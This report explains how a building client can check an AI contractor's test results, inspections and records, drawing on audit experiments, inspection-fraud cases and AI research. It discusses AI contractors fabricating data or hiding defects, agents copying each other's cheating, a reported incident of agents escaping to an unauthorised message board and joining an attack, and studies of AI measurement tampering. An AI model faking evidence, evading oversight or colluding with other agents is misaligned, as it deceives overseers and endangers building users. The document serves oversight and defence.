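An AI contractor will probably measure all 2,000 couplers and test far more concrete than the client can. That data would be useful if the client had grounds to trust it. The Code of Federal Regulations lets an American state use a contractor's results once its own tests confirm them, and the Federal Highway Administration recommends using two statistical tests together to decide whether the state's results confirm the contractor's.

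The F-test compares the spread of the two sets of results by dividing one set's variance (the square of its standard deviation) by the other's. The t-test compares their averages by dividing the difference between them by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. In both tests, a result beyond a published limit suggests that the two sets don't describe the same material.

Suppose the contractor reports 20 concrete strengths for the hall that average 47 newtons per square millimetre, with a standard deviation of 2. The client's laboratory has eight results from its own samples, averaging 44 with a standard deviation of 3. The F-test gives

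F = 3² ÷ 2² = 2.25.

The limit for samples of these sizes is about 3.05 if the client accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the scatter passes. Chance alone would typically make the averages differ by about 0.97, so the t-test gives

t = (47 − 44) ÷ 0.97 ≈ 3.1.

The limit here is about 2.06, so the averages fail the comparison. Both averages are well above the hall's minimum of 40, so a client who checked only for passes would have missed the discrepancy. Either the contractor's concrete came from better batches or one of the laboratories is measuring wrongly.

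The F-test can catch differences in scatter that the t-test misses. If the contractor's results also averaged 44 but had a standard deviation of only 1, the averages would match and F would be 9. Results that are too consistent might come from someone who discarded the awkward ones or made them all up. The Federal Highway Administration warns that some people have run the F-test, found a difference, then used a version of the t-test that allows for unequal scatter, found no difference in the averages and declared the data valid. It says a failure on either test means that the results haven't been validated. Somebody then has to find the cause, because the tests don't identify it.

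The client has to take its own samples to check the contractor's material. If the two sides split one sample and each test half, the comparison checks only the laboratories, because both halves came from the same place and the same batch. A contractor could provide excellent concrete for every split sample and poor concrete elsewhere, and the results would still agree. Split samples can still reveal a badly adjusted testing machine. To compare the split results, the Federal Highway Administration recommends a paired t-test, which tests whether the average difference between the halves is further from zero than chance would explain.

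It also advises against comparing a single government test with four to ten of the contractor's, as some agencies do, because one result varies too much to reveal anything but a very large difference. Small samples have the same problem to a lesser degree, and separate research for the Federal Highway Administration highlights the relatively high risks of doing as few check tests as agencies typically do. Suppose that the contractor's 20 results are on average 3 newtons per square millimetre too high, and that the contractor's and client's results both have a standard deviation of 3. The client would detect the difference about one time in three with three tests of its own, and nearly nine times in ten with 20.

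Neither test is much use against a contractor that has already seen the client's results, because an AI agent could easily generate 20 numbers with the same average and scatter. The contractor should have to submit its figures before it sees the client's.

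## Choosing inspectors and checking them

Comparing the contractor's results with the client's only helps if the client's results are true. Inspectors and laboratories can skip tests, invent numbers or keep quiet to please whoever hires them. Two large field experiments have measured the effects of changing how often auditors come, who picks them and whether anyone repeats their work.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

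Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for the work. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. Normally, each project had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government's audit agency. After the funding was set but before building began, Olken picked areas at random and told the 283 villages in them that the agency would certainly audit them. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

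Olken measured the missing money separately from the audits. Once the roads were finished, engineers arrived unannounced, dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places in each road, and measured the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about prices, and workers about wages. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had really cost, then compared the estimate with the cost the village had reported.

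Some material always disappears during construction, so Olken's team also built four 60-metre test roads and measured everything that went into them. When engineers examined these roads in the usual way, they found only one cubic metre of gravel for every 1.75 the team put in. Some of the gravel had probably slipped between the rocks, where the engineers counted it as sand. Without the test roads, they might have accused an honest village of stealing 43% of its gravel.

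In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. This drop of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%, falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and one way of analysing the data shrinks it to 4.8 points. The evidence is stronger when the count also includes spending on culverts and retaining walls, which gives a drop of about nine points. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced the missing money by about $468.

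The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. Almost all the missing money came from overstated quantities rather than inflated prices, probably because anyone can look up the price of gravel, but checking how much is in a road takes digging.

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly procedural ones, such as missing receipts or purchases made without written bids. They rarely found proof of theft. Villages that scored better on paperwork had less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the physical work didn't predict missing money.

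Messy paperwork was the auditors' best clue, and an AI contractor's paperwork will nearly always be tidy. Auditors who only read files and walked round the hypothetical hall would therefore probably find very little, even if they did so every week.

An AI agent may also lack the villages' reasons to fear an audit. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. An AI agent has no voters or neighbours to answer to, so audits have to threaten the payments or future contracts of the firm that owns it.

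The audits may have shifted some favouritism into hiring, which the auditors didn't examine, since more of the jobs went to project officials' relatives. A contractor that knows exactly what inspectors check might similarly economise on everything else, so the client should leave a few checks out of the inspection plan it shows the contractor.

Olken also tested monitoring by ordinary villagers. Sending out hundreds of invitations to the village meetings reduced missing wages, since workers wanted their own pay, but had no effect on missing materials. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads seem to have favoured people who liked the project when they distributed the forms. For the hall, this suggests that human subcontractors would be more likely to report unpaid work than thin concrete, and that any channel for complaints should bypass the contractor.

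These were small roads that villagers built without contractors, and the experiment lasted only one construction season. Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors they dealt with repeatedly, and suggests rotating the auditors.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times to measure emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473, and left the other 240 under the old system. J-PAL, the research network they belong to, summarizes the trial in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

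At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. Engineers from local colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings soon afterwards. Auditors knew that their readings could be repeated, but not when. In the second year, they also received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors reported readings just under the limit for nearly three-quarters of the plants, although only 19% were in that range when measured again. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' reports wrongly showed that a plant met the limit.

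The new system cut false passes by about 80%, although some readings still clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. A building client may therefore do better to change the terms on which it hires an ordinary inspector than to spend months looking for an unusually honest one.

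*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares individual auditors under the old system. Of the 17 whose accuracy could be measured, 15 reported less pollution than the repeat tests found, and for seven of those the gap was too large to explain by chance. Plants paid about 23,000 rupees on average for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. An auditor's easiest way to make up the difference was to skip some tests. More accurate auditors seemed to earn more, possibly because clean plants wanted a credible report, but 17 auditors are too few to be sure.

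The experiment introduced random assignment, the common pool, repeat visits and the bonus together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the 80% improvement. A client who adopts only the cheapest of them shouldn't expect the same result. Repeat tests were also easier in Gujarat, because a factory chimney is still emitting smoke a few days later, whereas a second inspector at the hall has to measure the couplers before the concrete covers them.

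Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither they nor the regulator can influence who audits which plant.

### Laboratories that made up results

Inspection fraud has happened in construction too. Testwell Laboratories, a leading materials testing company in New York, worked for contractors and building owners. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *People v. Kancharla* (2014), prosecutors alleged that the company replaced laboratory tests of proposed concrete mixes with a mathematical formula. Another program generated strength figures from the final result someone wanted. Investigators concluded that staff had altered test data several thousand times, on more than 100 projects.

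Some of the reports had suspiciously similar results although they were months apart, and others were ready within days although the building code required longer between tests. Testwell charged $300 or $500 for the invented reports, compared with about $4,000 for real laboratory work. As in Gujarat, the price was too low to pay for real tests.

Much of Testwell's other work seems to have been sound. In *People v Barone* (2012), one judge of the Appellate Division, First Department, noted that the alleged crimes brought in at most 0.5% of the company's 2008 revenue. The judge also quoted a developer who praised Testwell's inspectors for always being on time and never holding up a concrete pour. Busy clients notice punctuality, but it doesn't show whether the test results are real.

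A jury convicted Testwell's owner, V. Reddy Kancharla, and its vice-president, Vincent Barone, in 2010. After several appeals, both ended up with sentences of 16 months to four years, according to FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Vincent Barone*. Newsday's *Concrete testing company faces corruption charges* reported that by the time of the verdict, the city had retested 22 of the projects, including the new tower at the World Trade Center, and found them safe. The city was still waiting for results from at least 60 others. It had also set up a concrete unit that makes surprise visits and audits private laboratories' results in its own laboratory, according to The Architect's Newspaper's *Concrete Wrongdoing Set in Stone* (2010).

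Testwell's clients included contractors who had an interest in good results. On the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge, the client, not the contractor, arranged the testing, but it still received false results. The Hong Kong government's Civil Engineering and Development Department set up a laboratory to test the concrete, soil, rock and steel, and hired Jacobs China to run it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jail time for Jacobs China technicians who faked safety test results*.

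Prosecutors said staff changed the dates on computers to make it look as if they had tested the concrete cubes on time, the South China Morning Post reported. Concrete keeps hardening, so a cube tested late can look stronger than it was at 28 days. Staff also replaced real cubes with fakes. The courts convicted 19 staff members. The firm's former director of operations later received two and a half years in prison for hiding the falsification from the government, according to Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency, ICAC. The falsification cost the government an extra HK$58 million, including the cost of repeating tests, the South China Morning Post reported.

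An honest laboratory can also give a wrong result if someone tampers with the sample first. At Hunters Point, a former naval shipyard in San Francisco, the US Navy hired the engineering firm Tetra Tech to remove radioactive soil and show that the remaining ground was clean. Two of the firm's supervisors pleaded guilty to falsifying records in a scheme that replaced soil from suspect areas with clean soil. In 2018, a federal court sentenced each to eight months in prison.

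Similarly, a wastewater plant manager in El Reno, Oklahoma, put false samples into containers from a certified laboratory, sealed them and sent them for analysis, according to the Department of Justice. The seals protected the samples only from people who handled them after he did.

These frauds still happen. In November 2026, a court sentenced Derek McCoy, the chief executive of a Texas laboratory, to 12 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. J News Network's *Former CEO sentenced to federal prison* (2026), which relays the US Attorney's statement, says he falsified wastewater results for about three years to hide excess ammonia, phosphorus and *E. coli* bacteria. The prosecutors' earlier statement, in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026), says his laboratory both collected and tested the samples.

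| Case | Whom the tester or sampler worked for | Where the result became false | A check that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testwell | Contractors and building owners | In the laboratory's calculations and records | A second laboratory tests matching samples |
| Hong Kong bridge | The government, through an outside firm | In the laboratory, through false dates and fake cubes | The client keeps duplicate cubes and sends some elsewhere |
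| Hunters Point | The Navy, through the clean-up contractor | On the ground, before the laboratory saw the soil | A different firm takes new samples |
| El Reno | The plant itself | At the plant, before the manager sealed the container | The regulator takes a sample unannounced |
| Texas laboratory | Local treatment plants | In the reported results | Someone else takes a sample and has it tested elsewhere |

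In two of these cases, the government paid for the testing. Paying the inspector removes one motive for a false report, but inspectors can still want to hide missed deadlines, save labour or please a manager. The frauds on the bridge and in Texas went on for about three years, which suggests nobody independent was regularly repeating the tests.

### Hiring and assigning inspectors

The client for the hall should choose and pay the inspectors itself, and should not ask the AI contractor to recommend any. It should also ask how much of an inspection firm's other income comes from the contractor. A contractor that builds 50 halls a year could be the firm's biggest customer even if it pays nothing for the inspection of this one.

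The fee has to cover the time the inspection takes. If measuring each coupler takes ten minutes, an inspector needs more than four hours to measure 25. A firm whose price covers only one hour per pour is probably planning to skip most of the couplers.

Random assignment is harder for one client than for a state with hundreds of factories. A client could approve five or six inspection firms and pick one at random before each concrete pour. Lenders or insurers with many projects could run a larger pool of inspectors and pay them from a levy on every project. Either way, the contractor shouldn't learn which firm is coming until the inspector arrives.

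Rotating inspectors has a drawback, because someone who knows the building notices things a stranger would miss. A sensible compromise is to keep the same design checker throughout, since that person knows which joints matter most, and rotate the people who measure the joints. The person who takes a sample should also work for a different organisation from the laboratory that tests it.

### Repeating measurements blind

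A blind repeat is a second measurement by someone who hasn't seen the first. At the hall, an inspector measures couplers before a pour and sends the readings to the client. The client then picks some of those couplers at random and sends a second inspector to measure them with a different instrument. The robots must stay away between the two measurements, or the contractor can blame any difference on later work.

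Suppose the client samples eight couplers in each of the 20 pours, 160 in all, and repeats one in five. That is 32 extra measurements, or a little over five hours of work for the whole project. If the first inspector had made up ten readings, the chance of repeating at least one would be roughly

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The repeat may still not expose an invented reading, because the invented number can happen to be close to the truth. Two readings taken honestly will also differ a little. If each has a typical error of 1.5 millimetres, as with the ultrasonic probe, about 95% of the differences will be within 4 millimetres, so a difference of 12 needs an explanation. The average difference over all 32 repeats should be within about 0.75 millimetres of zero, so the client could also catch an inspector who adds 2 millimetres to every reading.

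Someone should also plot the readings. If most of one inspector's coupler readings fall between 40 and 41 millimetres, just above the minimum, while the second inspector's range from 35 to 48, they show the same pattern as in Gujarat.

In Gujarat, the regulator couldn't use the repeat readings to punish a plant, because they were meant to judge the auditor. The client for the hall has to act on the work as well. If a repeat reading finds a short bar, the contractor has to fix it before the pour, and the client has to find out why the first inspector passed it. An honest misreading may call for better lighting or training, but if the inspector invented the reading, everything they have passed is in doubt, including work already under concrete.

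### Planting known defects

Repeat inspections show whether two inspectors agree, but both may miss the same fault. To learn how many faults an inspector misses, the client needs some faults whose locations it already knows, much as Olken needed roads whose contents he knew. Airports test their screeners this way by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags.

To test an inspector at the hall, the client's engineer could assemble extra couplers with bars that are too short and tie them into the steel after the robots have finished. These pieces carry no load, and each has a hidden number. The engineer records their positions in a sealed list and also adds some sound couplers, so that the inspector can't pass the test by reporting every extra piece as faulty. The inspector knows that planted defects exist but not where or when.

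The engineer must remove every defect planted to test the inspectors before the pour. The hold point stays closed until someone has checked each removed defect off the list. The client should never weaken a real joint for a test, because someone might forget to repair it.

If an inspector finds 15 of 20 planted defects, the best estimate of the detection rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If the same inspector also finds six bad couplers that were not planted, there are probably about eight in total, but there could be 12. Planting more defects over several months will give the client a better estimate. The planted defects need to resemble real ones, because an inspector who easily spots a missing bar may still overlook one that is 5 millimetres short.

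An AI contractor may spot the planted defects with its cameras before the inspector does. If it reports them to the client, that is a good sign for its quality control, but it must not tell the inspector where they are. If it repairs them without reporting them, the client learns that its reports leave out defects it has found.

### What AI inspectors offer

An AI inspector could look at photographs of all 2,000 couplers, at any hour, and give the last as much attention as the first. It would not have to find many defects to match the human inspectors in the American bridge study, who found only 24% of the loose bolts. Using the client's own robot arm and ultrasonic probe, an AI system could also measure every coupler, which would take a person 333 hours.

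The client may need this help just to keep up with the checking. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of AI agents work on scientific problems for a few weeks. They estimate that fully reviewing the results would take them months, although they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

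Their procedure had a fresh agent review every result, and used mathematical proof or computation to verify results where possible. A fresh agent hasn't spent hours on the work it reviews, so it may notice a mistake that the original agent had stopped questioning. But if it runs on the same model, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way. A proof-checking program applies fixed rules however persuasive the argument sounds, and the nearest equivalent on a building site is probably measuring the work with a steel ruler.

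A human signature doesn't make AI inspection independent. Samsami cites research showing that human review can give a system legitimacy without controlling it if the reviewers lack information, time or standing. An engineer who approves 2,000 AI verdicts in an afternoon has very little time for each. The engineer would do better to measure 30 couplers and compare the results with the AI's.

### Errors that models share

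Agreement among several AI inspectors can be weak evidence, because they may all miss the same faults. Suppose 100 of the hall's 2,000 couplers are bad and the contractor's own AI checks passed them all. If the client's AI inspector missed 5% of them, five would go undetected. But if it had been trained on pictures similar to those used for the contractor's system and missed half of the bad couplers, 50 would go undetected. Ten more copies of that inspector, looking at the same photographs, could still miss nearly all 50.

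Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

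Those models are now old, and answering test questions is different from inspecting steel. Still, the result suggests that buying an inspector from another AI company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Developers train their models on much of the same public material, and rare construction faults may be missing from all of it.

The client can measure the overlap. It could build a test set of 100 known defects and have both the contractor's checking system and the proposed AI inspector examine them. Suppose each misses 20. If their misses were independent, the expected number that both missed would be

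100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.

An overlap of six or seven could be chance, but an overlap of 15 would mean the inspector adds little where the client most needs it. The contractor shouldn't keep the pictures afterwards, because it could train its system on them. The test set should also use real faults photographed with the cameras the inspector will use, since a model might recognise edited pictures as a test.

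### Cheating that could spread between agents

Shared errors need no contact between the builder's AI and the inspector's. Contact adds another possible problem, because agents may copy each other's misconduct.

An agent that wouldn't cheat when working alone might start cheating after it sees a teammate get away with a shortcut, and it might then use similar shortcuts on other tasks.

Suppose one of the hall's agents finds that the software accepts yesterday's torque readings copied into today's log. Other agents that read the log may start doing the same. If the client's AI inspector works in the same shared workspace, it will see that copied readings count as finished work. Rejecting the false entry may not be enough, so the client should also check what the neighbouring agents did and replace any AI inspector that saw the false entries with a new session with no memory of them.

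Agents can also create their own ways to communicate. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal security tests got onto the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents there, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. Telling the contractor's agents not to talk to the inspector is therefore weak protection, so the client should run its AI inspector on separate computers with no connection to the contractor's.

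### When a different model is independent enough

A different AI model can be independent enough to inspect work that people can still reach and repair, for example by checking wall finishes or counting bolts before the wallboards go on. It should come from another developer, use the client's own cameras and record its verdict before it receives the contractor's report. It should also have found a good share of the planted defects in a test, including those that the contractor's system missed. The client should repeat the test whenever either side changes its model.

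An AI inspector can check only what its instruments record. A photograph can show exposed threads or a missing bolt but not how deep a bar sits inside a sleeve. If the contractor's robot chooses the camera angle, the photographs may never show the bad side of a joint. The client should sometimes send a person to take a second photograph from a place the robot didn't choose.

For buried work that holds up the building, the client needs some evidence that doesn't depend on an AI model. At the hall, a person should measure the couplers at the feet of the main columns with a mark and a ruler, lower the weighted tapes down the tubes in the piles, and watch the laboratory pull sample joints apart. AI inspectors can also examine the same parts. If the AI reports that a bar is 42 millimetres into its coupler and the person measures 31, the pour should wait until someone finds out which figure is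 wrong.

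## Protecting photographs, sensor data and records

On an automated site, even a coupler measurement that an inspector takes with a ruler may pass through the contractor's systems before it reaches the client. An AI contractor may run the cameras, the sensors in the concrete, the wireless network and the document store. On the project website, the client for the hypothetical hall sees photographs of pour 7 that the contractor's software took, chose and labelled. Giving the inspector a separate camera doesn't help much if the pictures travel over the contractor's network to the contractor's server, where one of the contractor's agents could replace them.

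### How false evidence gets into the file

A genuine photograph can mislead, because the robot may have tightened the one coupler in the frame and left its neighbours loose. A working sensor can be in the wrong place, such as a temperature probe that has slipped out of the concrete and is measuring the air. A person or a program can change a reading after the sensor has sent it, or write the whole record weeks later and backdate it. The contractor can also leave out unfavourable items, so that the client receives good photographs of only 97 out of 100 couplers.

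Evidence of bad work can be lost without any intention to deceive. For example, software that deletes blurred photographs to save space will delete more of those taken in dark, cramped corners, where bad work is also more likely.

### Faked pictures of finished work

City employees have already used AI to fake proof of finished jobs. In April 2026, Jakarta's government reprimanded officials in the Kalisari district after someone marked a complaint about illegal parking "resolved" and attached a digitally altered picture, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Jakarta City Hall Reprimands Kalisari Officials Over AI-Generated Evidence* (2026). ThePrint reported that the Indian city of Gurugram dismissed an assistant sanitation inspector accused of generating photographs of a clean site instead of sending workers to clear an illegal dump. The OECD's *Gurugram Municipal Staff Fired for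 AI-Driven Fraud and Misconduct* (2026) says the city dismissed four employees in all, after an investigation that also found people using apps to fake their GPS location and record attendance. A photograph's location tag is therefore weak evidence of where someone took it.

Jakarta responded by changing its complaints app so that staff take the evidence photograph on the spot, inside the app. It also plans to add software that checks for AI edits, according to VOI's *DKI Provincial Government Opens Channel for Complaints of JAKI Manipulation*. The delivery company DoorDash already required live photographs, but a driver in Austin, Texas, still submitted an AI-generated picture of food at a customer's door. Small (2026), in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*, reported that the driver had marked the order as delivered immediately after accepting it. According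 to SlashGear's *DoorDash Bans Driver Using AI Images To Fake Deliveries*, the driver may have modified the phone so that the app accepted a generated image as a live one, and may have based the image on photographs from earlier deliveries to the same address, though nobody has confirmed this. An AI contractor would have thousands of photographs of the hall on which to base a fake.

The DoorDash customer exposed the fake by photographing the real door, and the Gurugram fake was discovered after a complaint about the rubbish. Nobody can check a photograph of a coupler against the real one once the coupler is inside a slab.

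An inspector can falsify records without AI by reusing old photographs. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Florida officials accused a home inspector of using the same pictures for many houses to show storm protection he may never have checked. The insurer, Citizens, lost more than $42,000 in premiums and spent $38,000 reinspecting every property. Some of the houses had protection that the reused pictures didn't show, so the false records also left out good work.

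Pictures can also show false damage. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a suspected AI-generated picture showing severe damage to a bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, and 32 services were late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The rail minister, Lord Hendy, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). The same approach seems right for the hall, where an anonymous photograph of a missing bolt would be a good reason to inspect the wall but not to reject it.

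The client's own evidence also needs protection. If the client's inspector photographs a bar that has barely entered its coupler, the contractor can now plausibly claim the photograph is fake.

### The backdated checklist at Hung Hom

At Hung Hom station, people created a false record without any editing software. After the reports of cut bars in May 2018, Hong Kong's Buildings Department asked the railway company MTRCL for detailed inspection records. Leighton, the contractor, had reportedly never kept the coupler log that the supervision plan required. So in June 2018 MTRCL's inspection team compiled a checklist from site photographs and a senior inspector's recollections, and dated it February 2017. The construction manager admitted this to the inquiry but couldn't remember whose idea it was, according to Yau's *MTR Corp employee admits inspection team backdated key checklist for platform*.

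MTRCL disclosed in a note at the bottom of the forms that they were retrospective, but much of their content was wrong. MTRCL had told the government that about 23,500 couplers joined the upper slab to the underground walls. The true number was much smaller, because a design change had lowered the top of one wall and removed many of the couplers. The people who compiled the records probably didn't know about the change. Hartmann and Hansford found that, as a result, the forms recorded a large number of nonexistent couplers as correctly installed.

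Leighton prepared similar checklists with the same mistake. They were unsigned and did not say they were retrospective, and their dates appeared to match those of the original inspection forms. The two companies' files agreed, but this proved nothing about what was built, because both companies had filled in what they expected from the old design.

These checklists were based partly on site photographs. Hartmann and Hansford held that a photograph may show that certain work was under way on a given day, but can't show that anyone properly inspected it. They therefore allowed photographs only as support for a proper quality record, which the people who did the inspection should sign at the time or shortly afterwards. The site's entry system couldn't show who had been there to inspect the work, because people came and went without being recorded.

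For the hall, the inspector should stand beside each coupler, enter its number and reading on a client-owned tablet, and attach a photograph. If that isn't possible, the inspector can write the record the next day, as long as it shows the date it was written and explains the delay. The contract should also say how long everyone must keep these files. On the Hung Hom project, the companies had to keep inspection certificates for 12 years but could destroy the hold-point forms as soon as the project ended.

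### What the technical defences prove

The simplest defence is for the client to own the cameras and sensors, check their calibration, connect them through its own mobile network and store the data on its own server. A fixed camera should have a survey mark in view so that the client can tell if a robot has knocked it out of position.

Most of the other defences use a hash, the digital fingerprint that the client already keeps for its design files. Changing even one pixel of a photograph changes its hash completely.

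To sign a photograph at the moment of capture, a camera computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret key stored in a chip to produce a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. A valid signature proves that a device holding the secret key signed this exact file. Content credentials are signed notes, in a standard format, attached to a file. They record which device made the file and which programs edited it. Some websites and programs remove these notes, so a picture without them may still be genuine.

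A trusted time stamp comes from an outside service. The client sends the service a hash of the photograph, and the service adds the time and signs both, without seeing the photograph. The signed stamp proves that the file existed by that time. If such stamps had been required for Hung Hom's inspection records, nobody could have obtained a February 2017 stamp for a checklist compiled in June 2018.

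A time stamp sets only the latest possible date for a photograph, since anyone can have a ten-year-old photograph stamped today. To set the earliest date, the client can ask for a photograph that includes something unpredictable. Suppose the client picks coupler 63 at random at 14:02 and issues a six-digit number to appear beside it, and the photograph arrives with a time stamp of 14:05. If the number was really in front of the camera, the photograph was taken between 14:02 and 14:05.

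An image generator could add the number to an old photograph in seconds, though, so this check works better against reused pictures than against AI-edited ones. The client can make faking harder by asking for a short video in which the camera circles the coupler while the client's own tagged steel block rests against the bar. Having the client's inspector hold the camera is safer still.

Sharing hashes protects both the client and the contractor. Each evening the client could combine the day's hashes into one and send it to the lender, the insurer and the contractor. If anyone later alters a photograph, including a client who wants an excuse not to pay, the others can prove it. The usual method combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one is left. With 2,000 photographs this takes 11 rounds, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. To prove later that one photograph was in the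 set, the client has to reveal only that photograph and 11 other hashes, and can keep the other photographs private.

The client should register only one hash for each item. Otherwise a contractor could timestamp two versions of a report, one with a pass and one with a fail, and later produce whichever suited it.

Hashes can't show that a photograph was never taken, so missing records need a different check. Before each pour, the client should list the records it expects, such as one for each of the 100 couplers. Its cameras should also number every picture. If the numbers run from 1 to 2,140 and the server holds 2,100 files, someone has to account for the other 40.

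| Defence | What it proves | What could still be wrong on the hypothetical hall |
|---|---|---|
| Client-owned device | The contractor's equipment did not collect the data | A robot has moved, covered or warmed the device |
| Signature at capture | A device with a particular key signed this exact file | The camera photographed a staged scene, or a screen |
| Content credentials | Which device and programs signed the file, and what edits they recorded | The same as above, and genuine files may have lost their credentials |
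| Trusted time stamp | The file existed by a certain time | The picture is much older |
| Unpredictable marker | Someone took or edited the picture after the client issued the marker | An AI system added the marker to an old picture |
| Published hash | Nobody has changed the file since publication | The file was false from the start |
| List of expected records | Which records are missing | The records that did arrive are false |

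Even all seven measures together don't prove that the scene wasn't staged. A robot could tighten one coupler properly, photograph it from 100 angles and label each photograph with a different coupler's number, and every signature and time stamp would still be valid. To catch this, the client needs wide photographs that show neighbouring couplers together, fixed tags attached by its own inspector, and someone who sometimes checks the couplers in person.

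A signature method that is secure today may also no longer be secure when the hall is 30 years old. The client should have its old files stamped again with a newer method before anyone can break the original.

### Research on tampered measurements

AI researchers have studied a similar problem called measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines it as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving them. Researchers were initially concerned about training that rewards good measurements.

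The researchers built four collections of text examples, each with measurements meant to show whether some outcome had happened. In the trusted examples, people understood the AI's actions well enough to rule out tampering. Some of the untrusted examples involved tampering, but nobody knew which ones. The detector had to find the false successes among cases where every measurement indicated success. Comparing the measurements with each other doesn't help, because they all agree.

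The client's people could similarly divide the hall's pours, watching every step of the first two and using them as trusted examples for judging the other 18. This would work only if the later pours resembled the first two, and the hall's columns may not look much like its foundations. In 2023, the researchers saw significant room for improvement in both the detection methods and the test data.

The more recent *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examines how a model arrived at its output. It also starts from a trusted set, in this case examples where the model is known to behave normally. It then uses influence functions to measure how much a new output and the trusted examples depend on the same parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If they have little in common, the new output may come from an abnormal internal process. In principle, this could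 flag a report of "all couplers tight" that the contractor's model had produced in an unusual way.

A client probably can't use this method itself, because it needs the model's parameters and AI companies rarely share them. The contractor could run it as part of its own quality control. An unusual process can also have an innocent cause, for example if the model is describing an awkward corner unlike any it has processed. And if the robots had the wrong torque setting from the first day, the trusted set would include reports based on that setting, and they would look normal.

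*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates the true state of something from the reading of it, an idea that is easier to apply on a building site. If only the reading is wrong, whatever depends on the true state is unaffected, but a change in the true state can also change its effects. So a client who doubts a sensor can measure something else that the real condition would have affected.

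### A temperature logger in curing concrete

The temperature of new concrete is a good case for this, because concrete gains strength more slowly in the cold. Suppose one of the hall's pours is a raised floor slab, resting on temporary props until it reaches 25 newtons per square millimetre. A common way to estimate when that happens is to multiply the concrete's temperature by the hours it has spent at that temperature. Suppose laboratory tests on this mix show that it needs 2,900 degree-hours. At 20°C, that takes

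2,900 ÷ 20 = 145 hours, or about six days.

In winter the slab might average only 12°C and need about 242 hours, or ten days. If the contractor's logger reads 8°C too high, its software will call for the props to come out after six days. By then the slab has really had only

145 × 12 = 1,740 degree-hours,

which is 60% of what it needs. On the laboratory's curve, suppose that corresponds to a strength of 20, not 25.

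The client therefore installs its own loggers. Before the pour, its engineer puts each one in a bucket of crushed ice and water, where it should read 0°C, and rejects any that is clearly off, such as one that reads 8°C. The engineer then ties the loggers to the steel, some near the middle of the slab and some near its edges, and hangs another in the air. Each logger takes a signed reading every ten minutes, so after 145 hours the client should have 870 readings from each and can tell if any are missing.

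The readings should also make physical sense. Fresh concrete gives off heat as the cement reacts with water, so loggers in the slab should show higher temperatures than the air for the first day or two. A probe that follows the air temperature exactly has probably come loose. A log copied from an earlier pour won't match the week's weather, although an AI system could simulate one that did.

Signed readings from accurate temperature loggers can still mislead if a robot leaves a heater beside them. The client could tie ten identical housings to the reinforcing steel and put loggers in only four, so the contractor would have to keep the whole slab warm to be sure of good readings.

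Drilled cores can check the strength predicted from the logger data. After the slabs have set, the client picks a few at random. A laboratory drills four cores from each, away from the loggers, and crushes them before anyone removes the props. The laboratory should first test cores from a trial slab of the same mix with a known temperature history, because cores usually test weaker than moulded cylinders. If single cores typically vary by about 10%, the average of four varies by about 5%, so an average 20% below the prediction is very unlikely to be chance.

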